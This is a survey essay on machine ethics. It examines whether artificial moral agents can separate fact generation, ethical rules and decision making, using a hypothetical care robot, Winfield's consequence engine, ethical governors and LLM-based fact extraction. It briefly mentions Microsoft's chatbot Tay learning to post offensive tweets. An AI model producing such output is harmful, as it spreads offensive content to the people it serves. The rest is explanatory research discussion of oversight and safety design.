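# Separating facts, rules and decisions in artificial moral agents

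## Artificial moral agents and the three parts of a moral decision

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act. It is part of the wider field of AI ethics, which mostly deals with people's conduct, such as how companies develop and use AI, whether their systems treat groups fairly, and who is responsible for mistakes. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technical side of machine ethics, dates most of the field's growth to the last 15 years or so and finds that its aims vary widely. Some systems make decisions, some only advise, and some try to imitate how people judge.

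Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent. "Agent" has a weaker meaning here than in philosophy. In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, a tutorial for students, Slavkovik (2022) counts anything as an agent if it perceives its environment through sensors and can act on it. A program's environment may consist entirely of data. For Slavkovik, whether a decision is a moral one depends on whose interests are considered. Choosing a restaurant by price and distance is an ordinary decision, but someone who much prefers meat to tofu and still ranks the vegan dishes higher because of animal suffering is making a moral one.

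One proposal for building artificial moral agents divides the work into three parts. The first turns what the machine perceives into facts, the second supplies ethical rules, and the third uses both to choose an action. This seems close to common sense, since people often argue about ethics in roughly this way. It is much less obvious whether engineers can build such a machine, or what they would gain by it.

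### Four kinds of ethical agent

Many machines affect people for good or ill without having any ethics built into them. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls these ethical impact agents. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time, and so are the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers built in ethical considerations, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

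An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct and applies them to particular situations, including those where the principles conflict. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements, but it has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends that research aim for explicit ethical agents because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting, but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

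The three-part proposal is about explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit one, because it contains no separate rule about honesty and is honest only in that its payout code works. The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is vague. Slavkovik points out that nobody can tell them apart without access to their programming. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues object in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* that no formal property defines any of Moor's categories, which makes it hard to write a specification for an artificial moral agent.

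Moor also suggests that people might predict what an explicit ethical agent will do from its beliefs in certain ethical principles, its understanding of the facts and its desire to perform the right action. This is very nearly the three-part split, but Moor offers it as a way to understand a machine from outside, much as a user might explain a word processor's corrections by its "belief" that a spelling is wrong. Such a description can be useful even if nothing inside the machine corresponds to beliefs, understanding or desire.

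### Ethical theories and ways of building them in

The rules can come from three main families of moral theory. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results. The best known, utilitarianism, favours the action that produces the greatest overall well-being, counting everyone it affects.

Deontological theories judge an action by whether it conforms to the rules or duties that apply in the situation. An action can therefore be wrong even if its results would be good, as when a duty of honesty rules out a helpful lie.

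Virtue ethics starts from the character traits of the person acting, such as justice, courage and temperance. The right action is roughly the one someone with those traits would choose.

Zhong and colleagues say consequentialism may be the most popular choice among programmers because it is easy to modify. They also mention a dissenting camp, the particularists, who judge case by case and treat every theory as a rule of thumb. If the particularists are right, the part of a machine that holds general rules can provide only rough guidance.

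Engineers can build artificial moral agents in two ways. In a top-down approach, they program the machine to follow a moral theory or a code of conduct, which gives them something to test its choices against. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of right and wrong, or from feedback, so nobody has to choose a theory. Slavkovik notes that reliable examples are scarce, and that a machine may learn something people don't recognise as moral, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it learned to post offensive tweets.

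Hybrid approaches combine top-down and bottom-up methods, for instance by letting a machine revise an explicit set of rules in response to new cases. The labels are loose, and Zhong and colleagues concede that readers may disagree about whether a system is bottom-up or hybrid. The labels describe where a machine's ethics comes from, not how it is stored, so a top-down machine can have rules scattered through its code and a bottom-up machine can keep what it has learned in an orderly list.

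### Facts, rules and a decision

A hypothetical care robot illustrates the three jobs. Its patient declined a 9:00 dose of medication. It is now 11:00, and going without the dose will start to harm the patient at 13:00. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again or notify a nurse.

Real systems have faced choices of this type. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how researchers connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots, which are small humanoids. GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns ethical principles from cases. The system had to choose among six actions, including reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer.

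Fact generation takes in sensor data, text or predictions, together with the list of actions available to the machine, and produces statements that ethical rules can refer to. Dennis and Fisher give this job to components they call evidential reasoners.

Rule generation derives rules from an ethical theory, a professional code, the norms of the people concerned or a set of already judged cases. The rules use the same vocabulary as the facts. Much of this work can happen before the machine encounters the situation.

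Decision making uses the facts, the rules and the machine's task to choose an action. In Dennis and Fisher's design, an ethical arbiter handles the ethical part by evaluating the options.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact generation | Medication log, clock, prescription, the three possible actions | The patient refused the 9:00 dose and has not taken it since; harm begins in two hours |
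| Rule generation | A nursing code, or cases that nurses have judged | Respect a refusal by default; while there is still time to avoid harm, give the patient a chance to reconsider |
| Decision making | These facts and rules, the three possible actions | Remind the patient again |

The rules in the table are only one possible set, and other nurses might well write different ones.

In symbols, let $o$ be what the machine observes, $A$ the actions open to it, $s$ the source of its ethics and $g$ its task. Then

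$$F = \text{facts}(o, A), \qquad R = \text{rules}(s), \qquad a = \text{decide}(F, R, A, g).$$

The last formula contains neither the observation $o$ nor the source $s$, so decision making depends on the observation only through the facts $F$ and on the source only through the rules $R$. An AI agent is usually described instead by a single function, the policy, which maps the agent's internal state straight to an action: $a = \pi(b)$. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "flattening problem", because ethical constraints and the pursuit of the task are merged into the same $\pi$.

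Published designs show how facts connect to rules. The artificial moral agent in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) is a family home with cameras, air conditioning and air-quality checks. It determines the state of the world from its perceptions, then makes a decision based on that state and on norms from several stakeholders. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent near a bridge. The fact that a person is in the water, written $D$, is the premise of a default rule (one that holds unless a stronger consideration defeats it), and the conclusion is an obligation to rescue, $\varphi_R$. The fact that a person is standing on the bridge triggers another rule, against pushing that person in. For either rule to apply, the part of the machine that generates facts must supply the rule's premise. If fact generation never produces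 $D$, the duty to rescue never arises, however good the rule is.

None of the three modules works out the options, which is one of the four steps Slavkovik lists in any decision: identify the problem, evaluate the objectives and preferences that apply, work out the options, and choose. In most programs, somebody supplies the options as data, as with the care robot's list of three. If the best option is to call the patient's daughter and that isn't on the list, the robot won't find it, however well it reasons about the options it has.

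### What makes the parts separate

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), the classic account of modularity, is much older than machine ethics. It lists three benefits that programmers expected from modularity: groups can work on different modules with little communication, change one module drastically without changing the others, and study the system one module at a time. On a test drawn from this account, modules are separate if they have a stated interface, meaning an agreed vocabulary and format for passing results to one another, and if engineers can replace one without changing the others.

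Parnas's example is a small program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas prefers to have each module hide one design decision, such as how the computer stores the lines, rather than divide the program in the obvious way, into modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. If the programmers later change how the lines are stored, they then have to change only one module. In the division by steps they would have to change every module, because all of them work directly on the stored lines. The two programs could still be identical in the form that the computer runs, since for Parnas a module is "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram".

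The three-part proposal, with facts first, then rules, then a decision, looks a lot like a flowchart. Parnas says that dividing a program by its flowchart leads to a bad division. The three parts are separate only if each hides some information from the others. Fact generation would have to hide which sensor or log entry showed that the patient refused. Rule generation would have to hide whether a rule came from a nursing code or from judged cases. A rule that mentions the voltage of a sensor in the pill dispenser breaks the separation, whatever file the programmer keeps it in.

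A program can therefore also reason in separate steps without having separate components. For example, the care robot could have one procedure that reads the clock, works out the time left before harm, compares it with a limit of one hour and sends a reminder or an alert. The steps are in a sensible order, but a nurse who thinks one hour is too short would need a programmer to edit the same code that reads the clock. Similarly, a language model can write down the facts, then a principle, then a verdict, but it has no rule component that anyone could take out and replace.

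Conversely, a system can have three cleanly separate components that do not match fact generation, rule generation and decision making. GRACE, the architecture of Jahn and colleagues, wraps around an existing AI agent, in their example a therapy assistant based on a language model. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, a Decision-Making Module picks the most useful action within those limits, and a Guard blocks anything that falls outside them. The interfaces are explicit, but the Moral Module handles both fact generation and rule generation, since it interprets the observations and holds the rules, while decision making is spread over all three components.

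### How the proposal took shape

By 2007 machine ethicists had separated the ethical decision from the work of gathering information for it. Act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian test to each individual action, shows why this seemed natural. A program that follows the theory in its simplest form needs as input the people each action affects and, for each person, the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure. It multiplies these three numbers, adds up the results for everyone and picks the action with the highest total. Finding the numbers is a problem for AI in general, while the ethical decision requires only arithmetic once they are available.

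Dennis and Fisher turned this division into an architecture. They began with existing systems, including the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposal to use lethal force, collects the evidence in logical form and vetoes the action if it violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. Dennis and Fisher found that only the governor systems explicitly described an evidential reasoner followed by a second reasoner that decides, though GenEth came close. They also noticed that the case studies either produced evidence in very simple ways or had somebody supply the facts in the right form. The early systems are therefore better evidence that designers can separate the two kinds of reasoning than that they can automate the production of facts.

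Their own design gives each ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, its own evidential reasoner. The arbiter that reasons over the results should be declarative, which means that its program is written as statements of what holds or what is required, not as a sequence of steps. They claim only that this allows "some separation of concerns". Speed of perception becomes a problem for the evidential reasoners, while explaining the decision and balancing the features become problems for the arbiter. They say that the architecture solves none of these problems by itself. They mainly separate the evidence from the reasoning about it, and they set aside the question of how the arbiter should get its rules.

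*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) makes the other separation, between the rules and the machine that uses them. Its design has three layers. The top layer, Genet, is a general specification of what an ethical theory consists of. The middle layer contains models of particular theories, four in the demonstration. The bottom layer fits those models to particular uses, and the paper works through three such uses. A user's moral outlook is then stored in a fairly small data file.

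In a 2023 joint paper, Nallur and three other leading researchers agree that programmers can formalise and implement ethical reasoning adequate for many applications, even if no single formalisation turns out to be ideal. They conclude that most current applications with an ethical impact "should take a formal route". Because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies in a concrete situation, they consider validation essential for now, through testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment. They also agree that people remain morally responsible for the machines they design. None of these points calls for separate components for facts, rules and decisions, although the paper could easily be read as endorsing that three-way split.

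The passages closest to this separation give the views of individual authors. Louise Dennis thinks some systems may need only a governor module with transparent rules on top of a less transparent system, while in other settings ethical reasoning has to inform every decision. Vivek Nallur wants machines that can switch between reasoning techniques, so that engineers can swap in a better one when somebody invents it. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu start by selecting a formal, declarative ethical theory, then automate the reasoning and build it into the machine's operating system. Nallur has misgivings about that starting point because more than one principle may apply in real problems.

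Dennis also gives an example that is relevant to the split. A smart home should turn on the lights for an evacuation at night, but lights use electricity, and the home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids any action with an intended harmful consequence, however good the overall outcome. Unless the engineers have recorded the use of electricity as harmless or unintended, the system will treat turning on the lights as forbidden. The mistake is entirely in how someone described the action, since the principle is sound and the logic is correct.

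### The three claimed benefits

Supporters of separation make three claims for it, which overlap with what Parnas's programmers expected from modules in general. One is that more people can understand and change the ethics if it is kept in a separate part and in a readable form. Jahn and colleagues argue that a single policy leaves the people it affects without any meaningful point at which to challenge a decision, and that GRACE gives them one. In the care robot's case, a nurse could read the rule about refusals and object to it without knowing how the robot detects a refusal.

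Dennis and Fisher hold that a modular design makes it possible to verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Jahn and colleagues likewise argue that when there is only one policy, every safety check has to cover all of it.

The last is reuse. If a theory does not depend on one machine's sensors or tasks, developers can use it again in another machine, or give one machine several theories to choose from. Genet's designers wanted to allow both, and to spare developers from specifying a huge set of moral values again for every use.

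## Turning perception into morally relevant facts

All three claimed benefits depend on the rules having facts to apply to. The care robot must complete five steps to produce those facts before it can apply any rule about refusals.

### From sensor readings to statements

The care robot starts with raw data: a log of the weight in the pill dispenser, pictures from a camera, sound from a microphone, a clock and the prescription. Detection software then recognises the patient, picks out the spoken refusal at 9:00 and estimates from the weight whether the pill is still in its compartment. Next, the robot has to predict the outcome of each of its three options, because a rule about harm at 13:00 concerns the future. It then translates the results into statements or scores in the rules' vocabulary and hands them over to the part of the system that applies the rules. Somebody has to decide how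 old a fact may be at that point and whether to pass on any doubt about it.

Translating sensor data into morally relevant facts is meant to discard nearly all of the data. Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, place this step between the sensors and the decision maker. Her example is a robot that should follow a path and stop for obstacles. Whatever its camera records, the decision maker handles only four situations, depending on whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path.

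Real vocabularies are larger, and their statements usually contain variables. In GRACE, the architecture of Jahn and colleagues, $W(X)$ means that the patient has expressed the wish $X$, and $D(X)$ means that $X$ is sensitive data. When a patient asks not to talk about family, the Moral Module must substitute that wish for $X$. GenEth instead gives each option a numerical score for each relevant ethical feature.

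### One evidential reasoner for each ethical feature

In Dennis and Fisher's proposed design, the robot's ordinary control system sends its options to the ethical arbiter, and the evidential reasoners assess them. If one option is to notify a nurse, a safety reasoner might report that this makes harm unlikely, an autonomy reasoner that it bypasses the patient's decision, and a privacy reasoner that it reveals the refusal to a third person.

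There are several reasoners because the features need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can show whether a robot will bump into somebody. Dennis and Fisher think that simulating flows of information might be enough to find privacy risks on social media, but probably not in a small group such as a family and its health workers. Simulation doesn't work for risks to free will and autonomy. In the care robot's case, whether the refusal deserves respect depends on whether the patient understood what skipping the dose would do, and predicting people's movements can't show that.

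A robot may sometimes have to ask for the facts it needs. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might first confirm that the owner knows the dangers and, if so, not interfere again. Generating facts can therefore involve actions, which can be annoying or intrusive, so this first stage is not quite as passive as the three-part diagram suggests.

It is also unclear what should count as one feature. Dennis and Fisher point out that GenEth's robot study puts "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, next to something as abstract as "good". Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft, treats avoiding people and avoiding other aircraft as two features, although both concern safety. The choice affects reuse, because a reasoner that reports a single safety value is no use to an arbiter whose rules rank collisions with people above collisions with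 aircraft. Dennis and Fisher also leave open whether the reports should include how certain the evidence is, how severe the effect would be, and which people it would affect and how many.

### Predicting consequences by simulation

A robot can check the safety of its options by simulating each one before it acts. Winfield, Blum and Liu call the component that does this a consequence engine in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). In their initial thought experiment, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The engine simulates the robot's four possible actions and rates the danger to the robot and the human in each case: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

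| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. The engine adds the last column, which shows that the human falls in unless the robot gets in the way. A short rule then favours the action least dangerous to the human whenever the robot's choice affects them.

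The researchers built this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the consequence engine, and others without it played the humans. Every half second, the engine started again from the current positions and simulated ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for 300 seconds of simulation, or about 30 candidate actions. The researchers tested a six-by-five grid of points around the hole and the robot's goal, because covering the whole arena would have taken too long. They also replaced the simple danger ratings with a formula that could score every point on the grid.

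*Towards an Ethical Robot* reports three trials. In the first, the robot was alone and steered around the hole every time. In the second, one proxy human headed for the hole, and the robot intercepted it in every run, making it turn away. The third had two proxy humans, both pointing at the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), a blog post of the same title, reports that the robot rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

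In the 14 failures, the engine correctly predicted that both proxies were in danger. Winfield's videos show the robot setting off towards one proxy, detecting the danger to the other, turning round and running out of time. The engine kept no memory from one half second to the next, so its output didn't record that a rescue was already under way. The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two proxies, but left it out because they thought ethicists should write it.

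These are good results for prediction, but the experiments barely tested perception. The researchers gave the robot the location of the virtual hole, and an external tracking system supplied everybody's position. The simulated world was fixed in advance, so the robot couldn't have responded to a second hole. The engine also assumed that each proxy would continue in a straight line at its current speed. The frequent restarts corrected small deviations, and the proxies, unlike most people, couldn't see the hole. If a person had seen the hole and was about to stop, the engine would still predict a fall and favour colliding with them to prevent it.

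According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, starting with consequences is practical because engineers can estimate them with a simulation, whereas it is much harder to work out how to build a robot with deontological or virtue ethics. Still, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), who built a second version, knew of only two earlier efforts that had put even limited moral principles into a robot, their own group's and the Andersons'.

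Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine with a cleaner interface, mainly so that they could prove things about it. Their simulation returns statements such as $\langle \text{human}, \text{hole} \rangle$, meaning that a human ends up in the hole, and a separate table assigns each outcome a severity. In the 2014 design, a 10 represented both the outcome and its severity. Now that these are separate, someone who thinks collisions deserve a 6 can change the table without changing the simulation.

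The cleaner interface still loses information. The rebuilt world is a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle, and at each step a human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The simulation outputs $\langle \text{human}, \text{hole} \rangle$ as soon as a human stands on a square next to the hole. The rules therefore work the same way for a 50% chance as for a certainty. This errs on the side of safety here, but might not if the rescue itself could injure someone.

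A later paper by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, puts the ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of an ordinary robot controller. This layer can generate options the controller did not propose, which the simulation must then assess like any others.

### What the rules receive when perception is uncertain

Suppose the care robot's scale and camera together give a probability of 0.9 that the patient hasn't taken the dose since refusing it. The interface can pass on only statements whose probability is above a threshold, or it can pass on the probability itself.

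| Interface | What the rules receive | Result at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.8 | "The dose was not taken" | The rule about reconsidering applies, and the robot reminds the patient |
| Threshold of 0.95 | Nothing about the dose | Only the default applies, and the robot accepts the refusal |
| Probability passed on | "The dose was not taken", 0.9 | Depends on what the rule says about a probability of 0.9 |

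If the 0.9 is accurate, then out of 100 such mornings the patient has missed the dose on 90 and taken it on 10. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot gives a reminder on all 100, and ten of those reminders are unnecessary. With a threshold of 0.95, it never gives one, even on the 90 mornings when the patient has missed the dose.

Let $p$ be the probability that the dose was missed, $c_n$ the cost of a needless reminder and $c_m$ the cost of staying silent about a missed dose. Reminding is better on average when $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_n$, which is the same as

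$$p > \frac{c_n}{c_n + c_m}.$$

A threshold of 0.8 is therefore right for somebody who thinks a needless reminder four times as bad as silence about a missed dose. For 0.95 the figure is nineteen times. Few nurses would accept either, and an engineer who picks 0.95 to keep out sensor noise may not notice having taken a position on the matter at all. (Whether any choice of facts can avoid this is a separate question.)

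A single threshold also has to work for every rule that uses the fact. A needless call to a nurse is worse than a needless reminder, so the robot should be more certain before it calls. If the interface passes the 0.9 to the rules, each rule can have its own threshold.

Premises can also pass a threshold individually when their conjunction would not. For example, a rule might have three premises: the dose was not taken, the patient is awake, and the prescription is still current. If each has a probability of 0.9, all three pass a threshold of 0.8. But if they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, which is below the threshold.

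The 0.95 case has a more serious problem. Many logic programs treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. Such a program receives no fact about the dose and concludes that the patient didn't miss it, even though the evidence favored a missed dose by nine to one. The obvious fix is to let fact generation report "unknown", so that the robot can check the dispenser again or ask the patient.

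*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an architecture in which neural networks handle perception and pass their results to a logical layer. Each statement comes with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, that add up to 1. These can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either. A broken scale would give (0, 0, 1), while evidence that pointed equally both ways might give (0.5, 0.5, 0).

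The rules can still use the extra number badly. Lerma and Peñaloza give an example, without measurements, of an agent that divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. If the data from one community are very uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's priority in proportion. That seems backwards, because a community with broken sensors may well be the one in most trouble.

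Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use numbers between 0 and 1 to represent how far a measurement belongs to a category such as "high". Their system derives a level of ethical risk from these degrees of membership and uses that level in decision rules written by experts. This suits vague terms such as "serious harm". Missing a dose may be a serious harm to degree 0.7 even when all the facts are known. The 0.9 in the care robot's case expresses doubt about a fact that is either true or false, namely whether the patient took the pill. If an interface sends both as bare numbers, the rules can't treat doubt and vagueness differently.

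### A learned governor for a robot arm

Trained networks are the obvious candidates for detection, and several designs now connect one to a symbolic decision rule. In March 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, described such a governor for a robot arm. It takes a written description of a task. A small language model, DistilBERT, estimates the probability that the task is ethically unsafe, having learned from ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor then calculates a risk score

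$$R_e = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - \max(\mathbf{p})) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{p}),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ contains the probabilities of the two labels. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The second term adds risk when the model's confidence is low, and the third adds risk for the spread of the probabilities. With only two labels, the spread is greatest when confidence is highest and zero at fifty-fifty, so one term falls as the other rises. Together they add between 0.05 and 0.1 whatever the model's output. The score is therefore close to a rescaled $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and gives the rules almost no extra information about uncertainty.

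The model correctly classified 2,039 of 2,782 test descriptions (1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable), an accuracy of about 73%. It wrongly flagged 22% of acceptable actions (324) and passed 33% of unacceptable ones (419). A conservative safety filter, as the paper calls the governor, would have the higher error rate on acceptable actions.

The probabilities are also a concern. During training, the error on the training data fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while the error on held-out data rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. A model that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Scores far above that come from a model that is often very sure and wrong, which is the worst case for an interface that passes probabilities on. The paper interprets the two clusters of risk scores, one near each end of the range, as a sign that the governor separates safe from hazardous tasks, but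 overconfidence would produce the same clusters.

It is also debatable whether this is fact generation. The input is a sentence, so the governor would rate "move the cup to the edge of the table" the same with or without a child's hand there. The output is already a moral label, and it omits who might get hurt and how, so nobody can apply a different ethical rule to it. The robot tasks were simulated, and the paper lists vision and the sensing of nearby people as future work.

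### Language models that extract facts from text

Much of what a care robot needs to know is written in nursing notes or messages from the family. Some recent systems use large language models to turn such text into input for a symbolic reasoner. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) prompts the language model Gemma 4 to find ethical dilemmas in a text and declare the moral facts as true-or-false variables for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together.

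Ordinary language fits such a format poorly. If a nurse writes "declined the morning tablet, says she'll have it after breakfast", a variable called "refused" has to be either true or false, and neither is quite right. The prompt also asks for duties that exclude each other where possible, which could lead the model to produce a sharper conflict than the text contains. Z3 can detect statements that contradict each other, but not whether a recorded refusal actually happened.

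The language model has a smaller role in *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments about a case. A user describes a fact, assumption or rule in plain English, and the model proposes a formal version of it. A separate symbolic engine works out what follows. Users can also edit the whole scenario by hand, without the model. When the model answers questions about the case documents, it is instructed to quote them word for word and name the file. A person can then check the translation against the quotation, though quoting doesn't guarantee that the translation is right.

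It is hard to measure how often language models get the morally relevant facts wrong, because there is no agreed list of correct facts to check against. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that instead had people compare pairs of answers, with nearly 600 participants in each. On 12 short cases from earlier research, four of six language models were better than lay people at identifying the morally relevant features. On 12 new cases, which had less loaded wording and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, three of the six did worse than lay people and none did significantly better.

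The gaps were modest. The weakest result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a lay answer. The lay answers were also better than typical ones, since the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. Still, the reversal makes sense given how people write test cases. Kilov and colleagues describe how test writers leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" or "lie" that make the moral issue obvious, and end with a forced choice. The writers have then already done much of the work of finding the relevant facts.

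Newer models seem more consistent at identifying morally relevant features. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list these features for 1,000 cases, with and without noise such as emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The average similarity in meaning between the two lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, although noise often changed how many features a model listed.

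The researchers say that stability doesn't establish correctness, since a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. An average can also hide the errors that matter most when applying a rule. Suppose a model lists ten features and noise makes it drop one. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the closest match for the dropped one is a loose 0.6, the average is 0.83, which looks stable. But if the dropped feature is the patient's refusal, the system won't apply its rule about refusals.

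### Missing facts and facts supplied by hand

A system can also miss a fact because its vocabulary has no term for it. Jahn and colleagues imagine a patient who tells the therapy assistant about going to the park to hurt themselves. The assistant has rules about sensitive data and about wishes, so it registers the patient's location as sensitive data and protects it. It generates no statement about foreseeable harm and takes no further action. After a human overseer objects, the system gains a rule to report foreseeable harm.

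The new rule will not be enough unless fact generation can also detect foreseeable harm, both in this message and in others that express it less plainly. Similarly, in the case of the refusal and the missed dose, a nurse can add a rule about nausea in a minute, but it will have no effect until some component can detect nausea. Changing only the rules works as long as the new ones rely on facts the system can already generate.

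Many early case studies avoided these problems by using ready-made facts. Arkin's group assumed that a weapon could identify its targets accurately and wrote the relevant information into the test scenarios. Ethan received plans already labelled with any collision or breach of the rules of the air. GenEth first learned from cases that people had compiled by hand. In her 2021 slides, Dennis still listed "getting the information necessary to start ethical reasoning" as an open question, along with how to reason about risk and uncertainty.

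## Whether the facts can be free of ethical judgement

The care robot can establish from its log that the patient declined the 9:00 dose. A nurse deciding whether to respect the refusal would also want to know whether the patient refused freely or gave in to a relative who distrusts the drug. The fact-generation module would then have to produce the statement "the patient refused freely", and it isn't obvious that this is a fact in the way the pill dispenser's weight is. If it takes ethical judgement to tell whether somebody acted freely, then some of the robot's ethics is in this module, which should contain none.

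### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The case for cleanly separating facts from ethical judgement goes back to David Hume, who complained in 1739–40 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states a version of Hume's Law on which any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs evaluative content in its premises. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) contrasts the statement "The door is shut" with the instruction "Shut the door", which does not follow from any number of descriptions of the door.

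Applied to the robot, the argument for separation runs roughly as follows:

1. Descriptions alone never settle what the robot should do.
2. Every decision therefore needs at least one ethical premise as well.
3. Designers can therefore keep the ethical premises in one module and the descriptions in another.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third also assumes that every premise is either purely descriptive or purely ethical, which doesn't follow from Hume's Law. The premise "The patient was bullied into refusing" might be both, so an argument containing it could satisfy Hume's Law and still leave the designers unsure which module the premise belongs in.

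The law does rule out deriving ethics from people's behaviour alone. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that people behave in racist ways, and that this implies nothing about whether they should. A designer can repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, but more observation can't justify that premise. Learning from experts is not much safer, since the paper also cites research that found professional ethicists about as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people.

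### Principles that generate empirical questions

In Kim and colleagues' proposed design, observation serves only to check propositions that the ethical principles generate, never to produce the principles themselves. The design starts from an action plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, then do A".

One of their plans concerns an ambulance. Let $C(a)$ mean that an ambulance under the control of agent $a$ can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights, and let $A(a)$ mean that $a$ will have it use them. If the ambulance drives itself, $a$ is the designer of its software. The plan $C(a) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$ means that $a$ regards the time saved as enough to justify the siren. Their generalization principle, which has its roots in Kant, requires agents to be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way. For the ambulance this gives the test proposition

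$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big).$$

Here $P$ stands for physical possibility, and $\Diamond_a$ means that $a$ can rationally believe the statement after it. The formula means that $a$ can rationally believe the siren could still save time even if all ambulances used it whenever it saved time, emergency or not. The plan is ethical only if the formula is true.

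Whether the proposition is true depends on how other drivers would react. If they heard sirens on every trip, including the trip back to the garage, they might start to ignore them, and the siren would stop saving time. Researchers can collect evidence about this without asking drivers whether misusing a siren is wrong. If most drivers would ignore the siren, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

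This division of labour is unusually clean, but the result of the test depends partly on how the plan is written. Adding "and someone's life is in danger" to $C$ produces a different plan, whose test proposition is probably true. Kim and colleagues want the plan to contain the most general conditions that the agent takes as justifying the action, so that a thief's plan mentions an item in a shop and not a wristwatch. For a machine, a designer has to decide what those conditions are. The test itself isn't purely empirical either, because what an agent can *rationally* believe depends on standards of good reasoning, though these needn't be ethical.

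Their autonomy principle, which is relevant to the refusal, forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it must regard as inconsistent with somebody else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if both actions could happen, or if the reasons for them can't both apply. In their example, a pedestrian has decided to cross the road to a bus stop provided that no cars are coming. Somebody who pulls the pedestrian out of the path of an unnoticed car uses force but doesn't violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the pedestrian never decided to cross with a car coming.

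Suppose a nurse considers giving the patient the drug by injection at 13:00. The injection conflicts with the patient's decision if they decided to skip the dose whatever happened, but not if they decided to skip it only if doing so did no harm. This is about the best argument for separation, because we no longer need the word "freely", and the robot or the nurse only has to find out what conditions the patient had in mind.

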